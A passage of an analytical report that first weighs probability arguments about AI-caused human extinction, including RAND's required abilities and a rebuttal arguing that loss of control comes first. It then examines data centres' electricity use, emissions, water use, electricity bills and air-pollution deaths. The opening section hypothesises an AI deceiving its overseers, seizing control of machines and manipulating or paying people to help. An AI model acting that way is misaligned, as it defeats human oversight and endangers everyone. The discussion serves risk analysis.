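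The calculation also goes wrong when people treat linked steps as independent. If five safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all five will fail together about 3% of the time. If all five depend on the same power supply or the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 50%. With weaker dependence, the first might have a 50% chance of failing and each of the others a 90% chance once those before it had failed, which gives 33%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence, because safeguards that look separate may share infrastructure, institutions or information.

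Links between steps can also make a disaster less likely. If the first failure alarmed people into strengthening the other safeguards, and each of those then had only a 20% chance of failing, the overall chance of disaster would fall below 0.1%.

RAND's four abilities are probably linked too. An AI that plans well enough to deceive its overseers may also be good at getting control of machines. If each ability had a 50% chance, multiplying them would give about 6%, which is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an AI would have all four.

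Unlikely routes to the same outcome can also add up. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total of about 26%. But a requirement shared by all the routes limits the total. If every route required an AI with the objective of causing extinction, and there were only a 10% chance that anyone would ever build one, the total could not exceed 10%, however many routes there were. RAND's list of four abilities is therefore more informative than its three scenarios, provided that every route to extinction requires all four.

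### The objection that loss of control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory disputed RAND's approach a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that those who seize power seldom kill everyone, and instead show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argued that once an AI, or a group of people using one, had control of humanity, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

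The Observatory is right that this order of events would change the analysis. An AI in lasting control would already command weapons and factories and have little need to hide. It could spend decades replacing its human maintainers with machines. It could also build whatever it lacked, so even the limited number of warheads would matter less. Only one of RAND's four requirements, the objective of causing extinction, would clearly remain.

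Extinction might not even require hostile intent. RAND's team argued that nobody could make the planet uninhabitable by accident, because doing so would involve hiding the work from people who would otherwise stop it. But if people had already lost the power to stop it, an AI pursuing some other goal might, as a side effect, destroy the conditions they need to live. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a catastrophe needs no hostile intent, though they would still want separate evidence for each step from a badly chosen goal to extinction.

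However, Rotterdam is weak evidence for how easily an AI could take control. The same ratio of deaths to population would mean about a million deaths among 8 billion people, fewer than Chin requires for a catastrophe, but this estimate rests on a single case. German troops had also invaded the Netherlands four days before the bombing, so the 1,150 deaths alone did not bring about the surrender. The occupation ended after five years, when other countries' armies defeated Germany. A species that had lost control everywhere could not count on outside help, but the example still shows that taking control does not guarantee keeping it for ever.

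The objection that loss of control comes first also doesn't explain how an AI would gain control and keep it, or what could stop it. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate public opinion or pay people to help, but concedes that this is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. One commenter on the reply defended RAND for deliberately choosing a narrower question, about the techniques that could kill everyone. That defence is fair, but the narrower question also means that the study gives no reason to worry less about loss of control.

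Some parts of the missing pathway can be tested. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching off a dangerous system works if people notice the danger in time, can find every component that matters, and can manage without the system. Operators could check whether they meet these three conditions for the AI agents they already run.

The two sides also disagree about policy. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This doesn't follow from the study, which examined whether an AI could cause extinction but did not weigh that risk against the benefits. Vermeer also overlooks the difference between a ban and a pause. A pause would delay the benefits rather than cancel them, though the delay would still harm people who needed a new medicine in the meantime.

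The Observatory describes RAND's position as "wait and see", which is unfair to Vermeer. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls for fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. The first three would help against human attackers as well as AI, but only while people could still enforce them. If the Observatory is right that loss of control would come first, research on keeping AI under human control deserves priority.

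## Electricity use and carbon emissions of data centres

RAND found that AI would not cause extinction just by speeding up ordinary warming, but warming can do enormous harm without causing extinction. Chin lists environmental harm among six catastrophic risks from AI, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This harm does not depend on what an AI model can do. Demand for AI leads companies to build data centres that use a lot of electricity, some of it from coal and gas, and the emissions damage the environment.

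Chin cites damage to the ozone layer as a historical precedent. Refrigerators worked well for their owners, but the chlorofluorocarbons in them thinned the ozone layer and exposed people everywhere to more ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. Refrigerators are a good example of a useful product doing worldwide damage as a side effect. But chlorofluorocarbons were a main cause of ozone loss, whereas data centres are one small source of carbon dioxide (CO2) among many.

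Chin assigns no probability or severity to any of the six risks, so the pathway doesn't show how much damage to expect. On current forecasts, 25 years of data centre emissions would warm the world by a few thousandths of a degree. Each year's emissions might still cause tens of thousands of early deaths.

### How much of the electricity is for AI

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's central forecast is about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and about 1,200 TWh in 2035. The 2035 figure could be as low as 940 TWh if investment slows, or as high as 1,640 TWh if people adopt AI faster and suppliers keep up.

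Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while the world's grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Even so, the IEA expects data centres to account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, with the rest coming from other uses, such as factories, air conditioners and electric cars.

AI accounts for only part of the 485 TWh, because data centres also stream films, store photographs and run the software of banks and shops. The IEA estimates the use of "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It expects their consumption to more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030. That implies they used about 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total for all data centres, and would use about half of the total in 2030.

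This split is approximate, because ordinary data centres run some AI and the specialised chips do some other work. By this split, blaming AI for all of the sector's present electricity use overstates its share about threefold. Blaming AI for all of the sector's growth is a much smaller mistake, because AI-focused data centres account for about two-thirds of the increase to 2030.

### Why total use rises as each query gets cheaper

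A simple question to a chatbot takes very little electricity. In 2025 Google put the median text prompt to Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what a 10-watt light bulb uses in two minutes. Google also reported that its energy use per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, thanks to more efficient models and better chips.

The IEA calculates that even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion AI queries a day (roughly the number of internet searches worldwide) would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, says data centres already use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Text chat therefore can't explain why companies are building so much data centre capacity.

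Some uses of AI take far more energy than a short text reply. In an IEA comparison using one medium-sized open model, a short text reply took about 0.05 watt-hours, while a reply that involved lengthy reasoning took 7.6 watt-hours. An AI agent, which plans and carries out a task in several steps on its own, calls the model repeatedly. With reasoning switched on, an agent task of four to six calls took about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much as the short reply. The agent figure is a rough estimate, and all three figures count only the electricity that the chips use. Generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply, depending on the video's length and resolution.

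If all ten billion daily queries were agent tasks at 50 watt-hours each, they would use about 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. A much smaller shift towards agent tasks would cancel large efficiency gains. If the energy for every kind of task fell tenfold, but one text query in a hundred became an agent task that used a thousand times as much energy as a text query, the average energy per request would rise by about 10%.

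Lower costs also encourage people to use AI more, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The largest AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier. Agents can add to demand even without new users, because they can keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer.

The IEA bases its forecasts on estimates of how many servers manufacturers will ship, how much power each will draw and how much more the cooling will need, not on guesses about how many questions people will ask. This makes the forecasts fairly reliable for the next few years, since chip factories take about two years to bring into operation, but less reliable for 2035. None of the companies that published figures per query has said how much of its planned capacity is for agents, video or training, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the demand will last.

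### From electricity to emissions

Emissions depend on how the electricity is generated. The IEA expects that by 2030 renewables will supply more than a third of data centres' electricity, gas about 30%, coal about 20% and nuclear power most of the rest.

Companies' statements about clean power can make their electricity sound cleaner than it is. Data centre companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of the sector's consumption. But a solar farm under contract may be far from the data centre and produces nothing at night, when the servers may run on gas or coal. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with low-emission electricity hour by hour by 2030, which would support a much stronger claim.

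The IEA projects that data centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, so they are about 175 million tonnes now. Electricity use would grow about two and a half times over the same period, so the forecast assumes somewhat cleaner power. The 350 million tonnes would be about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. World emissions from fossil fuels and cement will be about 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Data centres now produce less than 0.5% of that amount, and 350 million tonnes would be 0.9% of it.

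The IEA's estimate may be too low. Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, put the sector's 2025 emissions at 286 million tonnes, 57% above the IEA's figure. *The Energy and AI Nexus* (Singh, 2026), another presentation for the IEA, describes its figures as emissions from electricity consumption, so they probably leave out emissions from making chips and concrete. If emissions in 2035 were also 57% above the IEA's figure, they would be about 550 million tonnes, which is still only 1.4% of today's world total.

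The effect can be more visible in one country. Emissions from American power stations rose by 3.8% in 2025, and Energy Connects' *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025* attributes the rise to higher electricity use and more coal burning. These two causes are hard to separate. If a new data centre keeps an old coal plant open, it causes more pollution than its share of the grid's average emissions would suggest.

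### How much warming this would cause

The warming from CO2 is roughly proportional to the total amount that people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment gives a central estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Emissions of 350 million tonnes a year for 25 years add up to 8.75 billion tonnes, so the calculation is:

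8.75 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 °C ≈ 0.004 °C

The likely range is 0.002 to 0.006 °C. At 550 million tonnes a year, the central estimate would be 0.006 °C. Nobody could detect a change this small amid natural year-to-year variation. The world will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, including emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes, according to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. At that rate, the world emits as much in about ten weeks as data centres would in those 25 years.

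This is good evidence that data centres are not a main cause of climate change, but it is a poor reason to ignore their emissions. At the present rate, the world's emissions would add about 0.5 °C of warming over 25 years. If they came from a hundred equal sources, each would add only 0.005 °C, and the same reasoning would justify ignoring every one of them.

### How many deaths it might cause

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates how many people die because of one extra tonne of CO2. Bressler added a curve for how death rates change as the world warms to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. Bressler searched 100 studies and based the curve on three large ones, two of which accounted for how people adapt to heat. Bressler then used the model to compare deaths between 2020 and 2100 with and without an extra tonne emitted in 2020.

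If the world warms by 4.1 °C by 2100, the central estimate is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. If it warms by 2.4 °C, the estimate falls to 0.000107, because deaths rise faster the hotter the world gets. The table multiplies these rates by 350 million tonnes, the emissions the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035. AI's share would be roughly half.

| Warming by 2100 | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
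|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 °C | 60,000 fewer deaths | 79,000 deaths | 237,000 deaths |
| 2.4 °C | 76,000 fewer deaths | 37,000 deaths | 183,000 deaths |

These are deaths worldwide up to 2100 from a single year's emissions. An excess death is one that comes earlier than it otherwise would have, whether by weeks or decades. The low estimates are negative, presumably because milder winters might save more people than hotter summers kill.

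One year of data centre emissions adds only about 0.00016 °C of warming, but even that could kill many people. On the hotter path, the world warms by about 0.04 °C a year in the second half of the century, so the extra emissions make each level of warming arrive about a day and a half early. Bressler projects that by 2100 climate change would kill 4.6 million people a year through temperature alone, or nearly 13,000 a day. Bringing that rising death toll forward by a day and a half adds about 18,000 deaths by 2100.

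However, the rough check's result of 18,000 is less than a quarter of the 79,000 that Bressler's rate gives. The check combines Bressler's death toll with the climate panel's figure for warming per tonne, so some of the gap may come from how DICE calculates warming. Bressler acknowledges that other researchers have found faults in that part of the model, but left it unchanged. The check is much cruder than a run of the model, but it is a reason to treat 79,000 as a high central estimate.

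Burgess and colleagues argued that extreme emissions scenarios have become implausible, an objection that could also be made to the hotter path. If they are right, the second row of the table is the better guide.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Bressler counted only deaths from heat and cold, leaving out floods, hunger, infectious disease and war, because few studies gave usable worldwide projections for them. The count also stops in 2100, although much of the CO2 will stay in the air for centuries.

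Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, suggested a simpler rule of one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of CO2. This would give about 95,000 deaths from 350 million tonnes of CO2. The rate is similar to Bressler's higher figure, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because the two rest on very different projections of total deaths. Parncutt assumed that 2 °C of warming would kill about a billion people over one or two centuries, mostly through poverty, with a range from 300 million to 3 billion. Bressler projected 9 million deaths by 2100 from warming of 2.4 °C.

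"Tens of thousands of deaths" is a reasonable summary of a very uncertain estimate. A toll of that size makes data centre emissions a serious harm, even though they would never meet California's requirement of a single incident. Applied to 25 years of emissions, Bressler's central rates give between 0.9 and 2 million deaths. This is a slight overestimate, because later emissions have less time to cause deaths before 2100. That range is below Chin's threshold of several million, but the high estimate for the hotter path, about 6 million, meets it. The deaths would be spread across the world and over most of a century, so they would probably not overwhelm governments or hospitals by themselves.

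### What it would take to reach a tenth of world emissions

Chin calls the risk catastrophic because "drastically increasing carbon emissions could accelerate climate change, which may constitute a catastrophic risk". Whether this is alarmist depends on how drastic the increase would have to be.

A tenth of today's fossil emissions is 3.8 billion tonnes, about eleven times what the IEA projects data centres will emit in 2035. To reach that level, data centre emissions would have to double about three and a half more times after 2035. In the IEA's forecast they take a decade to double, and at that pace they would get there in about 2070.

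Data centres could reach a tenth of today's global emissions much sooner if recent growth continued. At 17% a year, their electricity use would double every four and a half years, and if power got no cleaner, the sector would reach that level in the mid-2040s. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Ten years at that rate would bring it to about 8,600 TWh, more than a quarter of the world's current electricity use, and would bring the sector close to a tenth of today's emissions by 2035. The reassuring forecasts therefore depend on growth slowing a great deal.

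Cost is the main reason to expect data centres' emissions to stay below 3.8 billion tonnes a year. With the cleaner power that the IEA expects in 2035, data centres would have to use about 13,000 TWh a year to emit that much, some 40% of the world's present electricity use. They would need a capacity of around 3,000 gigawatts, compared with 114 gigawatts in 2025. Advanced AI data centres cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers, so the expansion would cost more than $100 trillion at today's prices. The leading companies plan to spend about $715 billion in 2026, which will use almost all the cash their businesses generate. They could spend far more only if lenders and shareholders expected AI to earn enormous sums.

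Equipment shortages are a weaker barrier because they mostly delay projects. A new gas turbine can take around five years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Analysts estimate that factories can make enough advanced memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until 2027. The IEA expects these limits to ease after 2030 and thinks demand could then exceed its forecast.

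Some developers also plan to build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Companies around the world have plans for more than 100 gigawatts of such plants, mostly in the United States, but the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to power data centres by 2030. These plants remove one barrier to growth, but they commit data centres to fossil fuel and pollute the air nearby.

Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. But a company that loses in one county can often build in another, so opposition limits the sector much less than it limits any one site.

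Of these barriers, only clean electricity would limit emissions without limiting AI. If the electricity were half as carbon-intensive, consumption could double with no rise in emissions. Data centres' share of global emissions could also grow because other emissions fell. If everyone else halved their emissions, data centres' emissions would need to double about one fewer time to reach a tenth of the total, even though the world would be much safer.

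If data centres' emissions did reach 3.8 billion tonnes a year and stayed there for 25 years, they would add about 0.04 °C, still a small part of global warming. But by Bressler's central rates, each year's emissions would cause between 400,000 and 860,000 deaths, and the total would pass Chin's threshold within about a decade.

Chin's sentence does not overstate the danger, because it makes the danger conditional on a drastic increase. Even the IEA's highest forecast is for a much smaller increase. The slogan that AI is "burning the planet" is an exaggeration because it implies that AI is a main cause of warming.

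### What AI might save and what it might add

The opposite claim is that there is little to worry about. The Axios headline *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (April 2025) attributed that judgement to the IEA. The judgement is fair for data centres' own emissions, but the case for optimism also relies on emissions that AI might prevent elsewhere, and the evidence for those is weaker.

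The IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by around 5% in 2035. By Singh's figures, 500 million tonnes would be 1.5% of those emissions, so a 5% cut would be about 1.7 billion tonnes, or three to five times what data centres would emit.

Some of these applications already work. Software adjusts heating and air conditioning in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries in response to the electricity market. In Chile, an AI model forecasts output up to 15% more accurately than earlier methods, which lets the grid use more wind power.

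But the 5% is an estimate of what is possible, and the IEA leaves such savings out of its main energy scenarios. To achieve them, companies and governments would have to spread the best examples across whole industries within about ten years. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Some savings would also disappear as lower costs led people to use more energy, for example to keep their homes warmer.

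It is also misleading to set these savings against the emissions of chatbots, because many energy-saving programs use older methods or small specialist models, which need a tiny fraction of the electricity that the largest general models use. Most of the savings might therefore be available even if companies stopped building giant data centres. AI also helps oil and gas companies find and produce more fuel, and a full account would include the resulting emissions.

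Economic growth from AI could add more emissions than the data centres do. The IEA used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be, and raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6%. If that extra energy were as carbon-intensive as today's, it would add roughly 340 million to 1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The growth would also make people richer, a benefit that a carbon total doesn't include.

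In units of energy, the IEA's estimates for 2035 are:

| Effect of AI and data centres | Change in world energy demand (exajoules) |
|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres, central forecast | +4 |
| Faster economic growth | +6 to +19 |
| Savings from existing AI applications | up to −13.5 |

Added together, these figures give a range from a fall in energy use of about 3 exajoules to a rise of 23 if none of the savings happen. That rise would be about 5% of world energy consumption, which is about 450 exajoules. The IEA warns against treating such a sum as a forecast, because it is much surer of the data centre figure than of the other two. It also expects energy policy and technology to affect demand far more than AI-driven growth will. The "overstated" headline is right about the warming that data centres cause directly, but nobody yet knows whether AI as a whole will raise or lower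 emissions.

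## Water, electricity bills and air pollution near data centres

Carbon dioxide from data centres does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but water shortages, higher electricity bills and air pollution are concentrated in particular places. These local harms can be serious for the people there and still look trivial in a national average. For example, American data centres may take only about 1% of the water in public supplies in 2030, but the water requested for one of them was roughly all that Newton County, Georgia, had to spare. The most famous claim about AI and water, by contrast, makes a tiny amount sound alarming.

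### The bottle of water

The claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to write an email goes back to a 2023 paper by Li, Yang and colleagues. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, consumed 500 millilitres (ml) of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. Most consumed water evaporates, whereas withdrawn water also includes water later returned to the river or the sewer.

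Li and colleagues calculated this figure and did not measure it. They assumed that a response of 150 to 300 words took 4 watt-hours of electricity. They then multiplied by the water consumed per kilowatt-hour (kWh), both in cooling the data centre and in generating its electricity. For an average Microsoft data centre in the United States, the sums are:

Cooling: 0.004 kWh × 0.55 litres per kWh = 2.2 ml

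Power stations: 0.004 kWh × 1.17 × 3.14 litres per kWh = 14.7 ml

The 1.17 figure includes the electricity that cooling and other overheads use. Each response takes 16.9 ml of water in total, so one bottle covers about 30 responses. Power stations use almost nine-tenths of that water. A bottle would cover 70 responses in Ireland but only 10 in Washington state.

In September 2024 the Washington Post, working with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-4, a later model, used 519 ml of water to write a 100-word email. Fortune repeated the figure as "just over one bottle", and Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, traced it to Li and colleagues' paper. But in that paper, one bottle covered at least ten responses, each longer than the email. According to *A bottle of water per email*, illuminem's summary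 of the Post article, the estimate assumed 140 watt-hours per email. That is about 400 times what OpenAI later gave for an average query and 35 times the paper's energy figure, and the difference from the paper is enough to explain the whole increase in water. The Post warned that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify", according to an extract in the Water Education Foundation's *How much energy can AI use?*, but Crouse's headline had no such caveat.

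Google's own figure is far lower. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the median text prompt to Gemini at 0.26 ml, about five drops. They measured the electricity that Google's machines used, which is much better evidence than an assumption. However, they counted only the water that evaporates in cooling. They left out training, and also the water that power stations use, as *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out. At Li and colleagues' American rate, power stations would add about 0.75 ml, bringing the total to about 1 ml, or a half-litre bottle for every 500 prompts.

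Elsworth and colleagues unfairly compare Google's figure with earlier estimates of 45 to 50 ml, which they call orders of magnitude higher, because the 50 ml also included water used by power stations. For cooling alone, Li and colleagues' American average was about eight times Google's figure. The 45 ml came from a lifecycle assessment by the French company Mistral, and such assessments normally count much more than cooling. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave 0.3 ml for an average query without saying what it included.

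Longer tasks use more water. The IEA estimates that an AI agent's task uses 50 watt-hours, which would take about 210 ml at Li and colleagues' rates. Even so, individual use adds little to a person's water footprint. The average American's footprint, including food and goods, is about 1,600 litres a day, according to the blogger Andy Masley, whom Willison quotes in *The AI water issue is fake*. Ten AI-written emails a day would add about 0.3%, even at the Post's inflated rate.

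### The unit error in *Empire of AI*

The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, might need over a thousand times as much water as all the people who lived there (Undark, 2025). Masley questioned the figure, and Hao (2025) investigated and corrected it. A Chilean government document had given residents' water use in cubic metres but labelled it as litres, which are a thousand times smaller. The data centre could use up to 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. With the units corrected, that is 1.045 times the 5.10 billion litres that the 88,000 residents used in 2019.

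Simple division would have exposed the mistake. The original figure works out to 0.16 litres a day per resident, less than a glassful, for drinking, washing and everything else. The corrected figure works out to 159 litres.

A smaller disagreement remains over how much water the data centre would actually use. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, argues that it would use about 22% as much as the residents, because 169 litres a second is the most that Google could draw. Hao replies that there is no agreed percentage by which to reduce that maximum, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48% increase for three data centres in Spain. "Could use" is accurate for a permitted maximum, but Masley's figure is probably closer to actual use, because data centres seldom run at their peak water use. Even at his figure, one building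 would use as much water as 19,000 people.

Hao also corrected a sentence about AI's global water use, changing "consume" to "use". Li and colleagues had projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half as much as the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. They expected only 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres of this to evaporate. Most of the rest would pass through power stations and return to its source.

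### Where water is short

Masley calculates that American data centres accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, and most of their work was not AI. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the public water systems that supply most data centres. It projects that data centres will take 0.6 to 1.1% of the water these systems withdraw in 2030 if water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level. Their share of consumption would be higher, at 4 to 7%, because they evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, compared with 12% for other customers. Better cooling could halve these shares.

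Annual totals also don't show peak demand. Many data centres use most of their water on the hottest days, when households need more too. Their peak daily use is often six times their average, and water utilities have to build enough capacity to meet that peak. Han, Li and colleagues estimate that, without efficiency gains, data centres will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new water capacity by 2030. For comparison, New York City's whole supply averages about 3.8 billion litres a day.

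This demand falls on a few communities. The data centre in Newton County requested 23 million litres a day, and a water authority representative said, "we just don't have the water". In Virginia, according to a county's own records, raising one project's supply from about 8 to 30 million litres a day would impair development in other places that rely on the same water. Dry regions face the greatest strain. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), the American West and Southwest have roughly 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's water scarcity footprint, which gives more weight to water where it is scarce.

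Data centres' demand for water may raise residents' water charges or leave less water capacity for new homes and businesses. Sometimes the developer pays instead. In Wisconsin, one developer spent over $100 million on upgrades after requesting 4.5 million litres of water a day. In Indiana, a water scheme that will supply a data centre is costing over $1 billion, and the state is paying part of that.

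A data centre can stop using water by switching to dry cooling, and Google says that its new sites in water-stressed places will normally use it. But dry cooling needs more electricity when demand on the grid is highest. At one planned site in Louisiana, evaporating water will cut electricity demand by 25 to 35% compared with dry cooling. A town that has already run short of water may need 20 years to find a new source and bring it into service.

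There is no credible way for this harm to become a catastrophe. Water is hard to move over long distances, so a shortage in one county mostly stays there, and the local utility can refuse to connect another large customer.

### How a new customer changes other people's bills

A large new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its lines and power stations and sells 1 billion kWh, so it must charge 10 cents per kWh to cover that cost. If a data centre buys another 250 million kWh and the utility has enough spare equipment, the cost falls to 8 cents per kWh. If the utility must spend another $50 million a year on equipment and shares the cost among all its customers, it rises to 12 cents. It would stay at 10 cents if the extra equipment cost $25 million a year.

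A data centre also affects the wholesale price, which utilities pay for the power they resell. Grid operators generally run the cheapest power stations first, and the most expensive one they need sets the price. Extra demand can therefore raise the price of all the electricity in a market, until companies build new power stations.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres lowered average residential electricity rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect cheap power. So they used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would go. They argue that these plans should not otherwise affect electricity prices, after allowing for population and economic output.

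The 6% estimate is uncertain because the highway plans predict data centres only weakly, and roads may have affected electricity prices by attracting other industries. But its direction fits other evidence. According to the American Public Power Association, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest. In Virginia, where data centres use over 20% of the electricity, rates rose by about the national average.

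Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if companies can't build power stations and lines fast enough. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a presentation by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, gives a similar warning and cites the grid operator PJM as an example.

### Where costs rose and where they fell

PJM runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and for Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which power station owners promise that their stations will be available in a future year, and customers pay for those promises through their bills. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction to data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centres, or 46% of the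 total cost.

About 67 million people live in PJM's area, so $6.3 billion is about $94 a person for one year, although businesses pay part of it. The 38% is data centres' share of auction costs, not of electricity bills. The auction is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of a bill (PJM, 2026). Auction prices would have been higher without temporary caps, according to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2026). The monitor estimates that one cap saved customers $3.2 billion in the December 2025 auction (Utility Dive).

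Customers are also paying for data centres that don't exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December auction's cost to data centres, and Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of this was for ones not yet built. If developers cancel some of them, customers will have paid for reserves they did not need.

Applied Digital's data centre near Ellendale, North Dakota, lowered electricity bills. It uses surplus wind power and helps to pay for existing transmission lines. In 2023 state regulators approved a reduction of about $61 a year for a typical household, according to Prairie Public's *MDU electric customers will see a reduced bill, starting Nov. 1* (2023). News From The States reports that the utility now puts the benefit to its North Dakota customers at $45.4 million over three years. The regulators' chairman voted for the cut but warned that "this can disappear".

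The main difference between the two regions is spare capacity, so future bills depend on how quickly supply can grow. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled 371 announced data centre projects in Texas. In one representative case, the projects raised household electricity costs by 1.64 cents per kWh, which would add almost $200 a year for a household using 1,000 kWh a month. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and charges for transmission lines caused the rest.

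In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to stop data centres from raising other people's bills. But even if a company pays for every power line it needs, its demand can raise the wholesale price, and therefore those bills. In Zhou and colleagues' model, building gas power stations near the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents, but gas turbines pollute the air nearby.

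Higher bills hurt poor households most, because electricity takes a larger share of their income. Wholesale prices can fall again once supply catches up with demand, but customers pay for a new transmission line over decades, even if the data centre closes.

Of the electricity problems linked to data centres, blackouts come closest to being a catastrophic risk. PJM's auction for the year from June 2027 fell about 6,520 megawatts short of its reserve target, according to Utility Dive. That reduces the safety margin but does not mean that blackouts will follow. A deadly blackout would also require extreme weather or equipment failures, and grid operators would have to fail to limit the damage by cutting off some customers in turn. Even then, a regional blackout would be very unlikely to kill millions of people.

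### Deaths from power stations and generators

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimate that American data centres caused 433 early deaths and $6.7 billion in health costs in 2023. They calculated data centres' share of electricity use in each of 14 grid regions and assigned them the same share of the pollution from that region's power stations. They then added pollution from data centres' backup diesel generators, assuming these emit 10% of what their permits allow. They used COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate where the pollution would travel, how many people it would make ill or kill, and what those harms would cost.

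Power stations caused 401 of the 433 deaths, so cleaner electricity would save more lives than cleaner generators. By 2028 the total could reach 705 to 1,262 deaths a year, depending on how fast data centres grow. The Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* attributed all the deaths in the higher estimate to asthma, but the study counted deaths from air pollution in general.

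COBRA is a simplified model, and its data on other pollution reflect the rules of 2018. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues used a much more detailed model of the atmosphere in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (2026) and got a somewhat higher result for 2023. They estimated that pollution from power stations caused 513 deaths through fine particles and 137 through ozone.

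*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates a much larger cost of $24.6 billion for 2025, but 80% of that is future damage from greenhouse gases. The remaining $4.9 billion or so is from air pollution. At the roughly $10 million Muller assigns to each death, this comes to about 490 deaths, so all three estimates are in the hundreds.

These deaths come from all data centres, including those used for services other than AI, such as film streaming. Muller attributes $3.7 billion of the total damage to AI, according to TechBriefly (2026). If AI's share of the deaths equals its share of the damage, it caused about 75 deaths in 2025.

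Nationally, data centres account for about 1.3% of the health costs of burning fuel in power stations, factories and buildings. The burden averages $47 a year per household, but is about seven times that in the worst-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. People who live near these plants breathe the pollution but don't get the data centres' tax revenue.

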